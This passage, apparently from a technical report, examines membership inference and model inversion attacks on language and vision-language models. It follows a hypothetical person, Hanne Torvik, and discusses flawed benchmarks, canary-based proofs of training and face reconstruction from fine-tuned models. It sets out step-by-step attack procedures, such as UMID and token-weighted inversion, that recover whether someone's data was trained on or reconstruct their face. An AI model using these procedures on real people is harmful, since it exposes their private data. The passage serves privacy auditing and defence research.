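| Members flagged | 5,000 of 50,000 | 10 of 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 500 of 50,000 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 1% |

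Researchers usually test with equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes a positive result look more reliable than it would be in most real searches. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that at most 10 per cent of candidates were members. They attacked classifiers of images and shopping records, and gave the attacker 256 reference models. They trained the target with the usual precautions against overfitting, and didn't let the attacker tune the threshold on the target's own training data. The share of flagged records that were members often fell from nearly 100 per cent to much less. At very strict thresholds, retraining the model also changed which records the attack flagged.

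### Why the tests weaken on web-scale data

The door classifier at Hanne's workplace would train on its 10,000 photographs many times, and its error on them could end up well below its error on new ones. Developers often train a language model on its pre-training data only once. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of a second pass by training a small model for one pass on a full dataset and the same design for two passes on half of it, so that both versions processed the same amount of text. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. In a larger model, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

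After a single pass over the training data, with the usual ratio of data to model size, LiRA's AUC was below 0.7 for every model. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, which had 1 billion. But AUC rose and fell as model size increased, and larger models leaked more when the researchers kept the dataset fixed, so these results don't show that larger models are safer.

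Membership is also less clear-cut in web text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it. If another forum user quoted Hanne's post in a reply, a model trained on that reply was also trained on her words, even if the crawler missed the original. And if someone lightly edited her post before training, the model could have learned about her epilepsy from an edited version that no longer counts as her post.

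A positive result is also weak evidence that anyone could extract the text. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

### Test sets that gave the answer away

Earlier papers reported much better results, with AUCs around 0.8 on large language models without using reference models. Many of these results were flawed because researchers who did not know exactly what a model had trained on used dates to sort texts into members and non-members. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from 2023 or later. An article that mentions February 2023 can therefore be identified as a non-member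 without using the language model.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Debeshee Das and colleagues exposed the problem. Das's team trained a simple classifier on the words in each article, without using the model under test. The classifier identified 94.7 per cent of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, far more than the best published attack.

Holding back part of the original dataset avoids the difference in dates between training and held-out texts, but can create a subtler difference. Researchers often remove held-out texts that overlap with the training set, which leaves unusually distinctive texts in the held-out group. On some test sets built this way, a classifier that used only the words in the texts told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.86.

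*CheckMIABench* tests attacks on a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used before that point and those scheduled for later come from the same distribution. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks, none of which used reference models, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, which is no better than guessing.

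In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members in wording and, where they could, in quality and date. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of these, among the oldest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how well file-compression software shrinks it. Purpose-built maths problems raised the averages. Among the more effective attacks, AUC averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else.

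When Shi and colleagues undid the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others. A badly built test set can therefore hide a real leak or falsely indicate one.

### A coin flip for every document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document went into the training data. They then repeated a late stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion tokens. The developer's own run of this stage served as a comparison, since it used the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

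For 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Training raised the inserted document's probability more than its partner's in 85.4 per cent of these pairs, so a single exposure leaves a trace. Even with the partner for comparison, the basic test identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99 in 100 of its flags would be wrong. A refined score that allowed for noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8 per cent.

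| What the tester compares the model with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 at best | – |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.77 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detection at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Small differences add up over a collection, so an archive of posts is much easier to test than one post.

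The average covers sources with very different results, which matters for Hanne. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52.0 per cent of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. They attribute this to the posts being short and often formulaic, which makes their scores vary less. Hanne's post is more personal than a typical programming question, so it might behave differently. Even at the detection rate for forum posts, about 95 per cent of flags would be wrong if only one candidate post in a thousand had been in the training data.

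An outsider would also not have the twin. The AUC for forum posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745 after the further training that turns the model into a chatbot.

Repeated text is much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the test caught 6 per cent of those inserted once, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, although the last figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. Detection gets harder as training continues. Papers and posts inserted early in this stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end. Hanne's post could have appeared much earlier, during the 4 trillion tokens of training before this stage, and nobody has repeated that earlier training.

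Training on some documents also raised the probability the model assigned to similar ones. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained more probability from other papers in the training data than an inserted paper gained from its own inclusion. A test that compared 13 of these unused papers with unused forum posts wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the papers more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The test could fail in the same way on a group of epilepsy posts if the comparison posts were about gardening.

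### When the record is a picture with a caption

Unlike a text model's training records, a vision-language model's records pair an image with text, so researchers have to decide whether they are testing for the exact pair, for one half of it, or for any data about the person. A model might have trained on a person's photograph with a different caption, or on their name with someone else's picture, and whether either counts as a match depends on that decision.

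A tester who has both the photograph and its caption can measure how well a contrastive model such as CLIP matches them, since training pushes true pairs together. Another method gives the model several photographs of a person and a list of possible names, then checks whether it picks the right one. Both methods require the tester to submit a face. That is awkward for a regulator, who may not be allowed to handle people's photographs, and for Hanne, who would have to give her face to a system she distrusts to find out whether it was trained on it.

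### Testing with a name alone

In March 2026, Cheng, Ding and colleagues proposed UMID, a method that tests whether the training data included any picture paired with a given name, in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*. "PII" stands for personally identifiable information, such as a name. The tester needs the model's gradients, so in practice the developer must have published the model's parameters or given them to the tester.

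For Hanne, the test would go as follows:

1. Compute the embedding $v_t$ of the text "Hanne Torvik".
2. Start from random noise and keep adjusting it so that its image embedding moves closer to $v_t$.
3. Repeat this $n$ times from different noise, and call the final image embeddings $v^{(1)},\ldots,v^{(n)}$ and their average $\bar v_n$.
4. Compute how closely the results match the name, and how much they differ from one another:

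$$S_n=v_t\cdot\bar v_n\qquad D_n^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v^{(i)}-\bar v_n\rVert^2$$

5. Do the same for 100 strings of gibberish, which were surely never in the training data.
6. Train four anomaly detectors on the gibberish results, and answer "member" if at least three of them find the result for Hanne's name abnormal.

A name the model has learned gives the search a definite target, so the runs should end up close to the name and to each other, while runs for an unknown name should scatter.

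The researchers trained their own models so they knew whose photographs were in the training data. They chose 200 celebrities, included 100 of them with either one or 75 photographs each, and left out the other 100.

| Image encoder | UMID's accuracy, one photo each | UMID's accuracy, 75 photos each | Best earlier method, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 90% | 71% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 94% | 95% | 72% |
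| ViT-B/32 | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. On the two ResNet encoders, UMID did much better than methods that use photographs, but on ViT-B/32, a transformer, it did slightly worse than the best of them. UMID also worked for voices, with an accuracy of 91 to 93 per cent on one set of recordings and about 82 per cent on another.

It's odd that people with 75 photographs in the training data were hardly easier to detect than people with one, since more photographs should help if UMID detects memorised faces. Perhaps the two groups of names differed in some way unrelated to training, as in the flawed text benchmarks. Running UMID on a model trained on neither group would show whether this happened. The reported speed, under a second per name, is also hard to reconcile with 100 runs of 1,000 steps each.

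In a further test, only 10 per cent of the candidates were members, and UMID identified 90 per cent of those members with a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent. At those rates, about three quarters of the candidates it flagged would be members. If only one in a thousand candidates were a member, that share would fall to about 3 per cent at the same error rates.

Cheng and colleagues did not test any published CLIP model, because nobody can be sure who is missing from its training data. A positive result would also apply only to a name, so if two people are called Hanne Torvik, the test can't show which one's data was used in training.

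### Generative image-text models

A tester with no access to a generative model's internals can submit a photograph, ask for a description and compare it with the photograph's original caption. A close match suggests that the model trained on the pair. The tester must already have the caption to run this test. Other researchers have built tests around temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

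Amebley and Dibbo (2025), in *Are Neuro-Inspired Multi-Modal Vision-Language Models Resilient to Membership Inference Privacy Leakage?*, used caption matching to test a possible defence. Their "neuro-inspired" models take an idea from the brain, where neighbouring cells tend to do related work. During fine-tuning, the models get a penalty if their internal feature maps differ too much from blurred copies of themselves:

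$$\text{total loss}=\text{captioning loss}+\tau\times\text{penalty}$$

A larger $\tau$ forces smoother maps, which might capture less detail from individual pictures. For each of three datasets, the researchers used 400 image-caption pairs as members and another 400 as non-members. The table shows the attack's AUC.

| Model | Dataset | No penalty | τ = 2 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | COCO | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
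| BLIP | CC3M | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| BLIP | NoCaps | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| PaliGemma 2 | COCO | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PaliGemma 2 | CC3M | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| PaliGemma 2 | NoCaps | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| ViT-GPT2 | COCO | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ViT-GPT2 | CC3M | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| ViT-GPT2 | NoCaps | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline result is the drop from 0.94 to 0.71 for BLIP on COCO. The changes on CC3M and NoCaps are smaller, and in three cases the weaker penalty made the attack more successful. The standard deviations are between 0.10 and 0.20, larger than most of the differences. An attacker could turn the 0.29 for ViT-GPT2 into 0.71 by reversing every verdict, so that low score doesn't indicate better privacy either.

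Amebley and Dibbo conclude that the models remained about as useful. That holds for BLIP on COCO, but on NoCaps the stronger penalty cut the similarity between BLIP's captions and the originals from 0.65 to 0.50 for members. The attack also grew stronger with a setting called granularity, which seems to be the number of images the attack pools. If so, the high AUCs are for sets of pictures, and a test of Hanne's photograph alone would do worse. So far, these results are only weak evidence that smoother features might help.

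### When a positive result harms someone

An outsider learns little about Hanne from a positive result if the dataset is a web crawl, but a lot if it is her epilepsy clinic's letters. A model fine-tuned on those letters would also be easier to attack than a web-scale model, because the clinic has few letters and may train on them several times.

The danger is smaller than it sounds because the tester needs the record, and anybody holding the clinic's letter to Hanne can already read her diagnosis in it. Membership reveals something new only if the tester has a harmless-looking record, such as a routine blood test, or can test with less than the full record. UMID does the latter, which helps auditors but would also help snoops. If the clinic had trained a contrastive model on captioned photographs of its patients and published the parameters, an outsider could test Hanne's name without having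 a picture of her.

How much a result reveals also depends on prior suspicion. An insurer who ran the example test on a whole town where one person in a thousand was a patient would be wrong about 99 per cent of the people it flagged. If a colleague already thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Hanne was a patient, a positive result would raise that to 71 per cent. A negative result would only lower it to about 19 per cent, since the test misses nine members in ten.

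### Can it prove that a company used her data?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a test like Hanne's can't prove a model was trained on someone's data, at least for ordinary data and commercial models. To accuse a developer, Hanne would have to show that her test rarely gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on her post. To measure this directly, she would have to train such models, and she has neither the data nor the money.

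A writer testing whether a model was trained on her posts could compare their results with those for posts written after the model's release, but the later posts differ in date and topic. Her own unpublished drafts seem a fairer comparison, but the training data may include other people's quotations and discussion of her published posts. The test might then flag a published post that the model was never trained on. Even if the comparison posts matched hers perfectly, their results might not apply to hers, which could happen to be unusually easy for the model to predict.

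Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag close neighbours of a training record as members too. They describe how an accused developer could show this to a judge to discredit the auditor's evidence.

Zhang and colleagues do accept a test with planted random text. Suppose Hanne had picked a random nine-digit code and added it to her post before publishing it. Later she compares the model's loss on her code with its loss on the other codes she could have picked. If the model never saw hers, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For a set $X$ of possible codes, the chance that it lands among the best $k$ is

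$$\text{false-positive rate}\leq\frac{k}{|X|}$$

A person can add a code to her data, chosen at random from 1,000 possible codes, and later check how it ranks when the model scores all 1,000. A test that treats a top-ten rank as evidence of training has a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent, whatever else was in the training data. Watermarks, which work in a similar way, can also serve as evidence, as can the extraction of a passage too long to be a lucky guess.

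None of this helps with a post that Hanne published years ago without a code. It may not help much with a new post either, because a model is unlikely to learn a code that appears on only one page. A forum could do better by adding a different random code to every post and combining the ranks, as Banaei and colleagues did with pairs of documents. The combined result could show that the developer trained on the forum's posts, but not that it trained on Hanne's.

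The developer can search its training data for Hanne's text if it kept the data. A positive test result may therefore be more useful to her as a reason to demand that search than as evidence.

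## Model inversion and the assumptions that foundation models break

In model inversion, an attacker with access to a model tries to reconstruct the data it was trained on. Unlike membership inference, this doesn't require a record to start from. Researchers developed inversion for models like the door classifier at Hanne Torvik's workplace, which returns one score for each of 200 employees. Several steps of the method don't apply to foundation models.

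### Searching for an input with a high score

Suppose somebody has the door classifier's parameters and wants to see Hanne's face. The classical attack has four steps:

1. Choose the label "Hanne Torvik".
2. Start with a blank or random image and compute the classifier's score for that label.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score.
4. Change the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat until the score stops rising.

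Many images that look like nothing at all also get high scores, so the attacker adds a penalty for unrealistic images. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the attacker looks for the image $\hat{x}$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}),y)+\lambda R(\hat{x})$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the chosen label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the classifier's output and the label, often as the negative logarithm of the probability that $f$ assigns to $y$. The penalty $R$ is large for unrealistic images, such as speckled ones in which neighbouring pixels differ a lot, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

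Suppose a speckled image gives Hanne's label a probability of 0.99 and has a penalty of 5, while a smoother one gives it 0.80 and has a penalty of 1. With $\lambda=0.01$, the totals are 0.06 and 0.23, so the search selects the speckled image. With $\lambda=0.1$, they are 0.51 and 0.32, so it selects the smoother one.

Newer attacks use a generative prior, a separate image generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture. The attacker searches over $z$ instead of the pixels:

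$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\ \mathcal{L}(f(G(z)),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

The reconstruction is $G(z^*)$. If $G$ produces only faces, every candidate in the search is a face. This makes the search much easier, but it also means the attacker will get a plausible face even if the classifier has stored nothing useful about Hanne.

### From drug doses to faces

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "model inversion" in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*. They attacked a model that recommends a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's background, medical history and genes. The attacker knew a patient's dose and other details but not a certain genetic marker. For each possible marker, the attacker computed the dose the model would recommend, then guessed a marker that gave nearly the right dose and was common among patients. These guesses were almost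 as accurate as those of a model trained on the original data to predict the marker.

The attack was attribute inference in NIST's narrow sense, because the attacker filled in one missing detail of a known record. It relied on a general relation between genes and dose, so it would probably also work on patients whose records were never in the training data.

A photograph has too many possible combinations of pixel values to try them all. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradients instead. They trained three small networks to recognise 40 people from black-and-white photographs of 10,304 pixels each, and then reconstructed a face for every name.

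To judge the results, the researchers showed online workers a reconstruction beside five real faces. The workers could pick one or answer that none matched. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the workers were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with just under 20 per cent for guessing. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave fainter or blurrier faces, and the workers did worse. The other faces in each line-up were random, so a reconstruction that got only the hair or glasses right may sometimes have been enough for a correct match.

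On deeper networks trained on colour photographs, the pixel search tends to produce images that score highly but are meaningless to people. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score. Training teaches the classifier to tell real photographs apart, but not to give low scores to other images. Simple penalties help little because they favour smooth images in general, not faces in particular.

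*The Secret Revealer* (2020) got around the problem with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers trained a GAN on public images and searched only among the images it could generate. They report identification accuracy about 75 per cent better than in earlier work. According to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers work up to April 2026, attackers later downloaded ready-made generators, which raised the resolution from 64 by 64 pixels to 224 by 224, and some attacks needed only the classifier's top label.

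### What the method assumes

Recent attacks on face classifiers report success rates above 90 per cent. They depend on five conditions, all of which the door classifier meets:

1. The model has a fixed set of labels.
2. Each label belongs to one person.
3. The attacked network itself has stored the private features.
4. The attacker has a generator whose images resemble the private data.
5. Researchers can train a separate classifier to judge the results.

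### Labels and people

A generative vision-language model has no score for Hanne. It outputs a sequence of tokens, so the attacker has to choose both a question, such as "Who is the person in the image?", and the answer "Hanne Torvik". In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), Nguyen, Ho and colleagues average the mismatch over the answer's $m$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}\big(f(t,G(z),y_{<i}),\,y_i\big)$$

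Here $t$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. They found that some tokens depend on the image much more than others. Once an answer begins "Hanne Tor", a model that has learned the name can finish it without using the picture, so the last token carries little information about her face. Their new attack gives less weight to tokens that depend little on the image.

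Without fixed labels, a recovered face is also weaker evidence that the person was in the training data. Everybody on the door classifier's list was in its training data. Vision-language models, including CLIP, accept any text, so the search will return a face for "Hanne Torvik" even if the model was never trained on anything about her.

The link between a label and a person is looser too. The door classifier learned Hanne's label from fifty photographs that mainly have her face in common. On the web, her name appears with one picture of a race, and perhaps with several pictures of another Hanne Torvik. An image that matches the name well could show running kit and trees, or a mixture of two women.

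In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues restored this link. They fine-tuned vision-language models on two sets of celebrity photographs, using the same question every time and one name per person. One dataset had no names, so they invented 1,000 unique ones. This is a sensible first experiment, but the resulting models resemble the door classifier much more than a model trained on the web does.

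### Where the private features are

In the door classifier, the layers that process an image were trained on Hanne's photographs. Many vision-language models have separately trained parts, and developers often keep the vision encoder frozen while they train the rest on new images. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker must then rely on information in the projector and the language model. The gradient still passes back through the encoder to reach the image, but the encoder has learned nothing from the new images.

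A frozen encoder limits what the attacker can recover, because the projector and language model cannot store any difference between two photographs that produce the same embeddings.

It also makes a reconstruction harder to trace. Suppose Hanne's clinic fine-tunes such a model on photographs of its patients, and an attacker reconstructs the face of a patient who is a famous singer. The encoder may have learned her face from the web years before the clinic used the model. The source would be less uncertain for Hanne, who has one photograph online. Some developers update the encoder along with the language model, which avoids both problems.

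### A generator close to the private data

Somebody attacking a face classifier knows that the private data consists of faces and can download a face generator. The attack's success still depends heavily on how closely the generator's training images match the private data. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-scored 27 attack set-ups from earlier papers. One of them attacked a classifier trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The share of reconstructions that resembled the right person was 74 per cent when the generator was also trained on CelebA images and 48 per cent when it was trained on a different collection of faces.

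A foundation model's training data includes race photographs, passports, ultrasound scans and screenshots, so it has no single distribution for a generator to match. A realistic image of a passport, for example, is unrealistic as a face. Nguyen and colleagues still used a face generator for people, so their search could return only faces. If a model had memorised the banner behind Hanne, that attack would not reveal it.

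General-purpose image generators cover far more subjects, but their web training data may include the same photograph that the attacked model was trained on. A recognisable picture of Hanne might therefore come from the generator's training data rather than the attacked model. Researchers can check for this by giving the generator her name without using the attacked model.

### How researchers judge success

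Researchers usually use a second classifier to judge whether a reconstruction has succeeded. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) fine-tunes a face-recognition network on the attacked model's training data and counts a reconstruction as successful if this network identifies it as the right person. The second classifier has to be a different network because the search can find images that fool only the attacked model.

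Nobody can build such a judge for a model trained on the web, because there is no list of the people in its data. This is one reason researchers keep using small sets of celebrity faces.

The second classifier is unreliable even there. Ho and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0, a multimodal model from Google, each reconstruction together with four real photographs of the target, and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. In a trial with only real photographs, Gemini answered yes for 93.8 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person and for 4.4 per cent of those that did not.

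| Attack | People in the private data | Generator's training images | Successes according to the second classifier | Successes according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | Photographs (FFHQ) | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Photographs (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Faces in works of art (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | Photographs (CelebA) | 98.7% | 73.7% |

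FaceScrub is another set of celebrity photographs, and the attacks in the first three rows target the same type of network. In the first row, the second classifier accepted 90 per cent of the faces that Gemini rejected. Of all the faces it accepted, only about 29 per cent were likenesses by Gemini's standard. Faces from the generator trained on art matched their targets less often than strangers would be expected to by chance, yet the second classifier accepted nearly three quarters of them.

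A control experiment explains much of this. Ho and colleagues took unrelated photographs of real people, assigned each a random target name and gave them to the same second classifier. It accepted 0.9 per cent of them, compared with 89 per cent of the rejected reconstructions, so the classifier is not simply lax. The search finds patterns that raise the attacked network's score without resembling the person, and those patterns also raise the score from another network trained on the same photographs for the same task.

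Gemini may sometimes reject a distorted face that a friend would recognise, which would make the second classifier look worse than it is, although Ho and colleagues report that Gemini's verdicts agree well with people's. The two measures can also rank models differently. One of the attacked networks leaked 12 percentage points less than another according to the second classifier, but 2 points more according to Gemini. Researchers who used the second classifier to choose the safer design would have chosen the wrong one.

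For vision-language models, the second classifier seems too strict instead. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL that they had fine-tuned on FaceScrub, their three kinds of judge gave very different results:

| Attacked model | Second classifier | Multimodal model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 32% | 54% |

Perhaps the misleading patterns no longer carry over because a vision-language model and a face classifier have such different designs. But that doesn't explain why people accepted 54 per cent of the faces from Qwen2.5-VL when the multimodal judge accepted 32 per cent. Interpreting the human figures would require knowing how often the same people accept a stranger of similar age and appearance.

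### What counts as inversion

Researchers disagree about whether extracting training text is a form of model inversion. Fang and colleagues include it because they define inversion as recovering private information about the training data from a trained model. One of their examples is the attack that made ChatGPT output training text by asking it to repeat a word. Zhou and colleagues call extraction "an adjacent problem". They say extraction draws memorised strings out of a model by sampling, while inversion works back from an observed signal, such as a score or an embedding. They count the recovery of hidden prompts as inversion, because the attacker works back from the model's output to its input.

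Both surveys include attacks that fall outside their own definitions of model inversion. The definitions concern training data, although Zhou and colleagues' definition also covers sensitive characteristics that the model represents. A prompt that Hanne typed this morning is neither, yet both surveys count its recovery as inversion. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the recovery of data from gradients, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a separate attack.

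If extracting training data counts as model inversion, attackers have already inverted ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion. Otherwise, there is much less evidence that inversion works on large generative models, and much of it comes from models that researchers fine-tuned for the purpose.

It also affects which remedies seem relevant. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the classifier's scores stopped their 2015 attack when the attacker could only query the model. Rounding would not stop a language model from repeating a memorised email address.

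The choice of definition may also have legal consequences. Fang and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat any model that is vulnerable to inversion as personal data, but they are wary of it, partly because vulnerability is hard to measure. Under the broad definition, the proposal would cover a language model that repeats people's phone numbers, while under the narrow one it might not. The European Data Protection Board's test avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what researchers call an attack.

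Fang and colleagues also write that research is lacking on multimodal foundation models such as CLIP and SAM, a model that outlines the objects in an image. This is out of date for CLIP, which Kazemi and colleagues inverted in 2024. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks from 2025 and 2026 on both CLIP and generative vision-language models. None of the multimodal attacks they describe targets SAM.

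### When a typical face looks like Hanne

Suppose an attacker inverts a vision-language model for the name "Hanne Torvik" and gets an image of a fair-haired woman of about forty. Hanne's friends agree that it looks like her. The model may have stored something from her photograph on the running club's website. But it may have learned only that Hanne is a Scandinavian woman's name, and the generator may have filled in the rest with a typical face, which many women of that age look a bit like. In that case, the attacker would have got the same image if Hanne's photograph had never been online.

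The definitions don't settle whether this is a successful inversion. Fang and colleagues require a reconstruction to resemble the training data closely, and this one does. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) divides the early attacks into those that infer a missing attribute of a known person and those that reconstruct a typical example of a class. For the door classifier, a typical example of the class "Hanne Torvik" is a picture of Hanne, so reconstructing it exposes private data. When a model has no class for a single person, a reconstruction can be typical of its class without exposing anyone's private data.

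It makes more sense to call the likeness to Hanne a leak only if it depends on her data. One could test this as one measures counterfactual memorisation, by comparing models trained with and without her photograph, using the same generator, prompt and judge. If 30 of 100 reconstructions match Hanne when her photograph is in the training data and 26 match when it isn't, the photograph accounts for only about four of the matches.

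In a separate 2015 experiment, Fredrikson and colleagues made a related comparison using models trained on lifestyle surveys. Their attack inferred sensitive answers with no false positives for people in the training data, but was much less precise for everyone else. An attack that relied only on general patterns should have worked about equally well for both groups, so the difference is good evidence that the models leaked information about individuals.

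An easier check than training a second foundation model is to repeat the attack with invented names of the same kind, such as "Ingrid Solvik", and count how often the results look like Hanne. This works because the foundation model accepts any text, whereas the door classifier has no score for an invented name. If the invented names produce her likeness just as often as her own, the original picture is no evidence of a leak. If her own name produces it more often, the cause might still be data about another woman called Hanne Torvik.

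A false likeness can also harm her, for example if a stranger trusts the picture and confronts her in the street. Removing her photograph from the training data would not prevent this kind of harm.

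## Inversion attacks built for image-text models

A generative vision-language model outputs its answers as tokens, so an attacker who wants to reconstruct Hanne Torvik's face has to decide how to use each token of her name to guide the search. Nguyen and colleagues compared four methods. All four keep the classical objective of searching a generator's inputs for an image that makes the model give the right answer, but they differ in how they use the errors on several tokens to change one image.

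### From tokens to updates

Take a name with three tokens, "Hanne", "Tor" and "vik", and an attacker who can afford 60 updates:

1. Token-based inversion changes the image to make "Hanne" more probable, then "Tor", then "vik", and goes through this cycle 20 times.
2. Convergent token-based inversion makes 20 updates in a row for "Hanne", then 20 for "Tor" and 20 for "vik".
3. Sequence-based inversion computes the loss on all three tokens and makes one update from the average, 60 times.
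4. Adaptive token weighting does the same with a weighted average, in which tokens that depend more on the image count for more.

The weights come from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its input while it processes a token. The attacker adds up the attention that token $i$ gives to the image, $\alpha_i$, and divides it by the total for all $m$ tokens. With $\mathcal{L}_i$ as the loss on token $i$:

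$$\beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

For example:

| Token | Attention to the image | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanne | 0.30 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Tor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| vik | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The weighted loss is $0.6\times2.0+0.3\times1.0+0.1\times0.2=1.52$, and the plain mean is 1.07. The weights matter because they set each token's share of the update, not because they raise the total. "Hanne" counts six times as much as "vik", while the plain mean would count them equally. The attacker recomputes the weights at every step because attention shifts as the picture changes.

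Attention is only a rough guide to how much a token reveals about a face. A model can attend to part of an image without that part affecting its answer, so the weighting could favour the wrong token.

In the experiments, the researchers drew 2,000 random images from the generator and kept the 16 with the lowest loss as starting points. Each search then ran for 70 updates. The researchers altered each result in ten random ways and kept the eight with the lowest average loss. This removes images that fool the model only when unaltered.

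### Results on fine-tuned models

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, MiniGPT-v2 and InternVL2.5) on photographs of faces paired with names. They also fine-tuned LLaVA on photographs of dogs paired with breeds. The attacker had white-box access to the models, including their attention values. The generator for faces was based on a public collection of photographs, and the researchers trained the one for dogs on public dog pictures.

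The table compares the four methods on LLaVA. It gives the share of reconstructions that Gemini 2.0 accepted as the right person or breed.

| Method | FaceScrub (530 people) | CelebA (1,000 people) | Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 44.3% | 39.7% | 61.5% |
| Convergent token-based | 31.2% | 18.7% | 48.5% |
| Sequence-based | 59.2% | 64.9% | 75.9% |
| Adaptive token weighting | 61.0% | 67.1% | 78.1% |

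The two sequence-based methods did much better because a single token gives an unstable signal, and some tokens hardly depend on the picture. This affects the convergent method most. Its final updates target the last token, which the model can often guess from the rest of the name, and they probably undo some of the progress made on the first. At the end of the search, fewer than 30 per cent of its images still made the model give the target name.

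With the sequence-based methods, the model named the target more than 95 per cent of the time, but on FaceScrub Gemini classed about four in ten of the images as not looking like the target. An attacker without a photograph of Hanne could not rely on the model's answer to tell a good likeness from a bad one.

The weighting added little. Over three runs on FaceScrub, it raised the average from 57.8 to 59.5 per cent, and results varied by about a point between runs. The conventional second classifier showed a clearer gain, from 33.5 to 37.8 per cent. The choice of loss had a much larger effect. The weighted method reached only 41.2 per cent with the usual negative-logarithm loss, which gives almost no gradient once the model is nearly certain of the token. The best loss, taken from earlier attacks on classifiers, instead raises the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability,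 and adds a penalty if the model's internal values stray far from those for ordinary photographs.

The attack also works on models other than LLaVA. With the weighted method on FaceScrub, Gemini accepted 47.9 per cent of the faces reconstructed from MiniGPT-v2 and 55.1 per cent of those from InternVL2.5.

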